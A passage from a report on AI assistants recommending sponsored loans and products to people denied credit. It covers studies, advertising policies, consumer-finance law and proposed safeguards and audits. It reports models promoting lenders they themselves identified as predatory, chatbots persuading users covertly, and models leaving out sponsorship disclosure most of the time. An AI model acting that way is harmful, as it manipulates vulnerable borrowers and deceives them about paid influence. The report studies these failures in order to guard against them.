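The instruction let the model decide whether to promote the two lenders, and Claude's result shows that a model can decline. According to Wu and colleagues, the other models promoted the lenders even though they identified both as predatory.

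The rates in the second study may be somewhat too high. Maier and colleagues counted a reply as promotion if it contained a lender's name or a phrase such as "payday loan", so a warning against payday loans would count too. They read 30 replies and concluded that this inflated the rate by less than 2%, but 30 replies are too few to show that. Still, a rate near 100% is unlikely to come mainly from scoring errors. Most of the models date from 2025 or earlier, though one of the open-weight models, released in April 2026, had a rate of 97%. Neither study reports how often the models suggested payday loans without a sponsor, and the users in these tests never mentioned a denial.

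Models were often less likely to recommend the expensive, sponsored flight to poorer users. When Maier and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that the site earned a 1% commission, it recommended that flight to 15% of users with $500 and 93% of those with $200,000. Raising the commission to 20% made little difference. This pattern may not protect someone who has been denied credit, because being short of money makes a loan seem relevant.

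Instructions to put the customer first didn't always work. When Wu and colleagues told models to act only in the customer's interest, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Adding a request to the user's message worked better. When the user asked for a neutral comparison table and then the cheapest acceptable flight, the open-weight models chose the sponsored flight 1% of the time on average, down from 47%, and the two OpenAI models never chose it. Asking only for the cheapest acceptable flight cut the open-weight average to 2%, so the table may have contributed little. The researchers didn't test either request on loans.

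*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested whether people follow such recommendations by having 2,012 participants choose an e-book to keep. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone choosing at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time. The detection score is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across participants. Anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.

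| What the participant used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| A search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| A chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| A chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| A chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

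The labels and warning lowered the share who chose a sponsored book by 5.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Most of the influence came from the chatbot's words rather than the position of the books. Borrowers might pay closer attention to a label because a loan matters more than a free book, or they might be in too much of a hurry.

### What the assistants' advertising rules allow

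OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), as updated on November 20, bar ads from ChatGPT conversations that reveal "serious financial hardship", unstable housing or a serious health condition. OpenAI decides case by case which US advertisers may promote credit cards, personal loans and insurance. The policy bans ads for credit repair, debt settlement and debt assistance, and lead generators must disclose their role before they collect personal information. The ban on debt assistance ads probably protects people from some bad products, but it may also exclude nonprofit counselors.

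OpenAI originally kept ads out of all ChatGPT conversations about financial advice, but ended that blanket ban in April 2026. It began admitting more financial brands in May, according to Marketing Brew's *ChatGPT is making room for ads from regulated verticals*. In July, SE Ranking, a marketing company that sells ad tracking, found ads on 26% of 50,006 commercial prompts, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT*. SE Ranking's data can't show whether ads appeared in conversations where OpenAI's rules prohibit them.

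It is unclear whether a denial counts as serious hardship. If the man writes that his bank refused him and his power will be shut off on Friday, it probably does. If he asks only which lenders accept people with a credit score of 590, he may look like an ordinary shopper, although he could be in the same trouble. OpenAI doesn't rule out ads just because a user mentions a sensitive subject in passing.

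*Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Google also announced ads in AI Mode, its conversational search, in ten more countries, and ads on follow-up questions in the US. Google promised to label them clearly. In December, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context* (Horne, 2026) reported that a Google DeepMind job listing describes ads for the Gemini app that would draw on several messages in a chat. Such a system could combine a denial, a due date and a low income that the user had mentioned separately. By contrast, Anthropic said in February 2026 that it would keep Claude free of ads.

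A developer's ban on ads doesn't cover every product built on its models. A lender could still instruct its own assistant to promote a partner's loan, subject to the developer's rules on honesty and permitted uses.

### What the law forbids

Federal law bans unfair, deceptive and abusive practices in consumer finance. A deceptive practice misleads people about something that matters to their choice, as Credit Karma's claim of "pre-approval" allegedly did. An unfair practice causes substantial harm that people can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by the practice's benefits. Abusive practices include taking unreasonable advantage of people who reasonably rely on a company to act in their interests.

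The ban on abusive practices is the most useful one against steering because it can apply even when every statement is true. The CFPB advised in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024-01* (2024) that companies that run comparison tools can break the law by favoring products whose providers pay them, as can lead generators that send people to one lender instead of another for money.

Industry lawyers objected in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB warns digital comparison shopping operators and lead generators* (2024) that the CFPB had not discussed the disclosures these companies commonly use. The objection has some merit, because someone who knows lenders pay a site has less reason to trust its ranking. But the e-book experiment suggests that many people follow a paid recommendation even when the seller labels it as paid.

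The CFPB withdrew the circular on May 12, 2025, together with its circulars on AI and denial notices, but the statute behind it, the Consumer Financial Protection Act, did not change. State attorneys general can still enforce the act's ban on abusive practices, although they have less power over national banks. They can also use their own states' consumer laws, including California's, which covers abusive practices. In December 2026, New York regulators were asking who pays for the cards and accounts that AI assistants recommend, according to PYMNTS's *New York Regulators Examine the Business Behind AI Financial Advice* (2026).

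The ban less clearly covers a general assistant. The act applies to companies that provide consumer financial products or services, including some financial advice, and to their service providers. The maker of a general assistant could argue that it is neither kind of company. A lender that secretly instructs its own assistant to push a costly loan would find that argument much harder to make.

### The case for second-look offers

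Lenders argue that a rejected applicant may suit a different product or another lender. A lender can pass a rejected application to a partner that accepts more risk, which the industry calls a second look. This can spare the applicant several more applications. Intuit, which owns Credit Karma, similarly claims that its app in ChatGPT reduces declines by showing people products they are more likely to get.

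The argument is partly right, because lenders use different rules. But a second look widens access only if the applicant would not have found an equally good offer alone. A high approval rate doesn't show this, because lenders can approve more people by charging enough to cover more defaults. To support their case, lenders would have to publish the interest rates their referred customers paid and how many repaid without borrowing again.

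A loan offer inside a denial notice may also distract someone who should be correcting an error. A lender could first explain the reasons and the right to dispute them, then ask whether the person wants to see other loans.

### How well the safeguards would work

The simplest rule is to ban paid offers from any conversation about a denial. An institution's assistant can apply it easily, because the institution's records show the denial. An independent assistant has to infer the denial from what the person writes, and will miss some cases. The rule should also cover sponsored wording in the answer, since in the e-book experiment the chatbot's words had far more effect than placement. The ban would block some useful second-look offers, so the person could ask to see paid offers, but the assistant shouldn't keep prompting them to ask.

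When the person does want offers, ranking them by total cost would help. Ordinary software should do the ranking, because the flight experiments show that a model may not follow an instruction to put the customer first. The ranking must also include options that pay no commission, because the cheapest lender that pays the assistant can still be a bad choice.

The assistant also needs a realistic estimate of what each loan will cost, including the likely renewals of a payday loan. Some products don't look like loans. Apps that advance people's wages, for example, often charge fees or ask for "tips". More than 95% of the advances from apps that deal directly with consumers carried a fee or a tip, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *10 million Americans are using advance loan apps to get their paychecks*. The ranking should count tips as part of the cost.

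Disclosing payment is necessary but weak protection, as the e-book experiment showed. A company also can't leave disclosure to the model. When models in Wu and colleagues' flight experiment brought up a sponsored flight that the user hadn't asked for, they didn't disclose the sponsorship 65% of the time on average. Even Claude 4.5 Opus, which almost never promoted the payday lenders, omitted the disclosure 98% of the time. Separate software should therefore add a label, which could state what the adviser earns, such as "This lender pays us $80 if you borrow."

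Companies should also not use signs of distress to choose ads. The assistant needs the date of someone's power shutoff to suggest options that arrive in time, but an advertiser doesn't. The ban has to last beyond the conversation. Otherwise, a person who writes about a refusal on Monday could see a loan ad while planning meals on Thursday. People outside the company can't easily check this because they see the ad but not why it was chosen, so a regulator would need the company's targeting records.

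Researchers could audit assistants against all of these rules by posing as denied applicants. They could send the same question from invented people who differ in only one respect, such as whether they mention a denial, a shutoff date or a low income. They would send each version many times, with and without a sponsor, and check whether the assistant named the cheapest option the person could get, disclosed any payment, and recommended only licensed companies.

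An audit's results can depend on which model scores the replies and how that model is set up. When Maier and colleagues had three language models judge the same flight recommendations, the share judged to favor the sponsor ranged from 47% to 71%. In an early version of their test, one judge produced a rate of 4.7% because a limit on output length cut it off before it gave its verdict. An auditor should publish the prompts, replies and code, and have people check a sample of the scores.

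Auditors can't use simulated applicants to find out that a third of real customers will be refused after an assistant tells them they are pre-approved. For that, they need the company's approval records and the results of its tests of different wordings, which were central to the FTC's case against Credit Karma.
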